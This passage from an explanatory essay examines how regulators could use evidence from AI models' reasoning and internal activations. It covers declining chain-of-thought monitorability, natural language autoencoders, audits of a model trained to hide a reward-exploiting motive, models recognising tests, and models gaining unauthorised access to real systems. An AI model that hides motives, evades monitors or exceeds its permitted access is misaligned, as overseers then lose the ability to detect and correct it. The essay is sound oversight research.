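The argument is more convincing if the bank is the actor and adopts the model's rationale as its own. Suppose a refusal letter gives high debt as the reason, and the applicant proves that the debt was repaid. The bank must reverse its decision or admit that the letter didn't give the real reason. Either response helps the applicant, even if the model's text was unfaithful. But this works only for reasons the bank has put in writing. If ethnicity drove the refusal and the letter mentions only debt, the applicant will dispute the debt instead of the real reason.

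### When models write less of their reasoning

These comparisons are easier when models need to write out their reasoning, and in late 2026 they need to less and less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

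One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* is by researchers who had previously forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

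OpenAI's system card for Astra states that the model is better able to control its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects OpenAI's models. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some later stages of training made models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

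Hint-test results are hard to compare over time when a new version of a model writes out its reasoning less often than the old one. Suppose hints change the old version's answer in 100 cases, and it writes out its reasoning in all of them and acknowledges the hint in 60. Hints also change the new version's answer in 100 cases, but it writes out its reasoning in only 40 and acknowledges the hint in 32. If the tester leaves out the cases with no reasoning, the acknowledgment rate rises from 60% to 80%. If the tester counts them as failures, it falls to 32%. Anyone publishing a trend should report how many cases had no reasoning to judge.

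This change affects the prediction test less, because a tester can always ask for an explanation afterwards. But predictors also improve, and a stronger one guesses more answers correctly without an explanation, so gains measured in 2028 with that year's models wouldn't be comparable with gains from 2026. A regulator would need to keep the same predictors and cases and rerun the older products alongside the new ones, which is possible only while providers keep the old versions available.

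Developers may be able to reverse part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a way to train models to retain as much information as possible in their chains of thought about what they will do. This made the models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks easier to predict, even for models that had not first been made harder to monitor. The training doesn't use feedback from any particular monitor, so the model has no specific monitor to evade. Still, a chain of thought that predicts the answer well could leave out a cause that matters to a court.

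In Europe, developers may have to report such changes officially. Researchers have called for monitorability evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes these evaluations part of what developers file with the AI Office, which supervises the models.

Some models now do part of their reasoning in internal numbers that they never turn into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) applied the hint test to such models by examining their internal activity. How well a monitor could detect reliance on a hint depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could see, than on whether the model reasoned in words.

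## Reading a model's internal activity as evidence

A language model turns each word or part of a word, called a *token*, into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network changes those numbers. These intermediate lists are the model's *activations*. If an applicant's address contributes to a refusal, it does so through the activations, even if the model doesn't mention the address in the refusal letter or anything else it writes.

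A regulator who distrusts a model's own account might want to see its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers need tools to interpret these, because nobody can tell just by looking at thousands of numbers that they represent, for example, an address. *Sparse autoencoders* break an activation down into recurring patterns, but a researcher still has to work out what each pattern means. A newer tool produces ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but also easier to believe when they are wrong.

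### Turning numbers into sentences

The tool comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe activations. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't mark the descriptions against an answer key. Instead, they check whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description alone:

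1. They run the model under study on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the *activation verbalizer*, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Another copy, the *activation reconstructor*, reads only those paragraphs and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The researchers measure how far the new list is from the original, and train both copies to reduce the difference.

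The two copies together are a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\bigr]$$

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *AR*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers convert this error into a score, the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

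Guessing the average activation, *h̄*, every time scores 0, and rebuilding every activation perfectly scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. To get each summary, they show Opus a piece of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. Training on these summaries brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and the joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

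### Why good rebuilding can come with a false description

The training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For instance, the two copies could develop a code in which paragraph order carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so there was little sign of a code.

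False details are a bigger problem. A description of a loan file might correctly say that the applicant rents their home but add an invented landlord. If the reconstructor doesn't use the invented detail, the score doesn't drop. NLAs invent details at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. A higher score is therefore not evidence that individual statements are more reliable.

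Because the verbalizer is also a full language model, it may draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. It might write that the applicant is probably an immigrant because people at such addresses often are, even though the bank's model never made that connection. A regulator who relied on this sentence would be accusing the bank based on the tool's own stereotype. The training summaries add another risk, since the researchers acknowledge that their instructions lead Opus toward certain answers and introduce unknown biases.

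An investigator can check the file to see whether an explanation has invented a landlord, but cannot check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring tokens. These findings come from claims about the text, however, and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

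### What the tests found

The researchers tested NLAs on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests don't show that NLAs find anything a reader would miss.

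Editing the descriptions gives better evidence that they capture something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, but the edit worked as intended only about half the time.

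An auditor needs to know whether the tool can uncover a hidden motive. For an earlier study, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. Its training material described an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it identified this motive.

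Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that auditors with NLAs won 12–15% of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found patterns for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them.

Access to the right training data could make NLAs unnecessary. Auditors who could search only the texts from the first stage of training often found the invented paper almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no added advantage. A bank's regulator might likewise learn more from the provider's training records than from the model's activations.

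The benchmark also shows how little a regulator should conclude when an NLA audit finds nothing. The motive was always there, and auditors without training data missed it at least 85% of the time. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses an audit that would detect one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

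$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 46\%$$

Real audits may well raise false alarms, and a benchmark with one guilty model can't measure how many. The choice of layer also matters, because NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned its habits but not the motive.

### How Anthropic checked its findings on Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, often long before it switched language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. These examples are convincing evidence because they exist independently of the NLA.

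In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA text, Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each internal pattern contributed to an output.

The NLA text also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This reading is reasonable, but it comes from the model's developer, and a court deciding whether a user had been misled might want an independent assessment.

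The hardest claims to confirm were about whether the model recognised that it was being tested. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, NLA text showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. If a lending model recognises an auditor's invented applications, it may treat real applicants differently.

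Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, NLA signs that the model recognised a test stayed the same or became less common. When they pushed the activations towards or away from recognition, the signs became more or less common, as expected. These results support comparisons between tests but not the exact percentages. The researchers counted a response as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed a sign, so checking more tokens would have raised the figures. In one test, recognition appeared less often in the NLA output than it was openly stated in the model's own text.

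### Internal evidence in an incident investigation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The incidents would be more serious if the models knew they were attacking real systems than if they thought the systems were simulated.

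In July, Anthropic had said the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. It based this on their chains of thought, and later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. The new assessment used several methods. For Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, they gave these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
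| Reading the chain of thought | The model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in 1% of cases |
| Showing separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece | They judged 79% of it to be real |
| Asking whether its actions might do real harm | It acknowledged this 13% of the time, and 27% when told that the answer was private |
| NLAs | In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the NLA text indicated that they were real |
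| T-lens, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Signs of words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model described a simulation, against 8.2% in a control |

Anthropic considers the internal findings "inconclusive on their own" but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That caution seems right because the systems were real, so an NLA could have described them as real based on details in the surrounding text, even if the model did not doubt that it was in a simulation. Running the same count on a transcript from an actual simulation would show how often NLAs describe systems as real when they are not.

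In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, NLA text also suggested that Mythos 5 was making excuses to continue. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that argument.

The main finding, that the model's reasoning was biased, relies more on experiments that didn't require looking inside the model. At one decision point, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of responses acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely to go ahead as before. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the target was real.

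Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than internal evidence, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But it found that its new automated chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as having no real stakes. A monitor that used activations might have caught it, but it would have had to be more reliable than the NLA evidence was in this case.

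Anthropic investigated its own product with its own tools and often used its own models to grade the results. In Bovens's terms, the actor was also the forum. The revised account was less flattering than the July one, which makes it more credible. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders can read only its text and cannot rerun the model to check what the NLAs found.

### Who can check the evidence

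To check evidence from a model's internal activity, an outsider needs the model's weights or permission to run analyses on the developer's computers. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigate the incidents independently. The agreement initially covered eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts and to staff, who could share confidential information.

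In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news article that quotes the terms, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). If those tools include NLAs, METR could repeat the internal analyses instead of relying on Anthropic's summary.

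Publishing the results is harder. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. Evidence from activations could be redacted as architectural detail, because explaining it properly may involve describing the network. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

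METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't test the reasoning.

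In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

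Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI covers OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw chains of thought, past transcripts and safety documents. It doesn't mention activations, although Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's safety committee will receive the complete report.

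Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals, so it is probably the assessor most likely to work with activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

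### Why results from different laboratories don't compare

A regulator couldn't rank models by their internal evidence even if every laboratory gave the same assessor access to its models. NLA scores are hard to compare even between models from one company. The NLA for Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations less accurately than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests of what its descriptions contained. Anthropic trained the three NLAs for different lengths of time, and the models differ, so a regulator can't tell from the scores which model is easier to read.

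*LatentQA* presents a decoder that answers questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model is using an applicant's nationality. This is convenient when a regulator has a specific suspicion, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built question-answering tools of this type, rewording a question changed the tools' scores by up to 10% in either direction. If one laboratory reports unprompted descriptions and another reports answers to questions, their results may differ because of the tools.

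METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a comparison across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies went through the same exercise, but a shared test of internal evidence would also need cases with known answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, about Anthropic's arrangement with METR. She holds that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

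Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer a partial remedy. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, along with finished NLAs for several open models, and outsiders can try the tool through a public website. Researchers could plant a known motive in an open model, as Anthropic did in Haiku, and test whether each laboratory's tools detect it. They should also test models with no hidden motive, to measure false alarms. Such a benchmark would show which tools are reliable, but assessors would still need access to use those tools on the closed models that banks might buy.

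The computing power required limits who could take part. Jointly training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so reading every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of a long case file has to choose which parts to examine, and two auditors could choose differently.

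### How far the laboratories rely on these methods

Anthropic tries to confirm NLA findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. An NLA can show what an activation contains at one point, but not the procedure the model follows to reach an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present it as a complement to existing tools. It is also too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Anthropic still plans to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether models recognise tests without saying so.

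Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for working directly on the problems that matter most for making advanced AI go well, and reports that this approach has already proved more promising. In one of its examples, Anthropic changed the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the model less aware of being tested, without needing a full explanation of the network.

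A regulator would need a fairly complete explanation of a lending model to show that nationality played no part in a refusal. An NLA's explanation is incomplete, but it can suggest that nationality did play a part, and the regulator can then test this with paired applications. If the test confirms it, a court does not need to see the NLA text.
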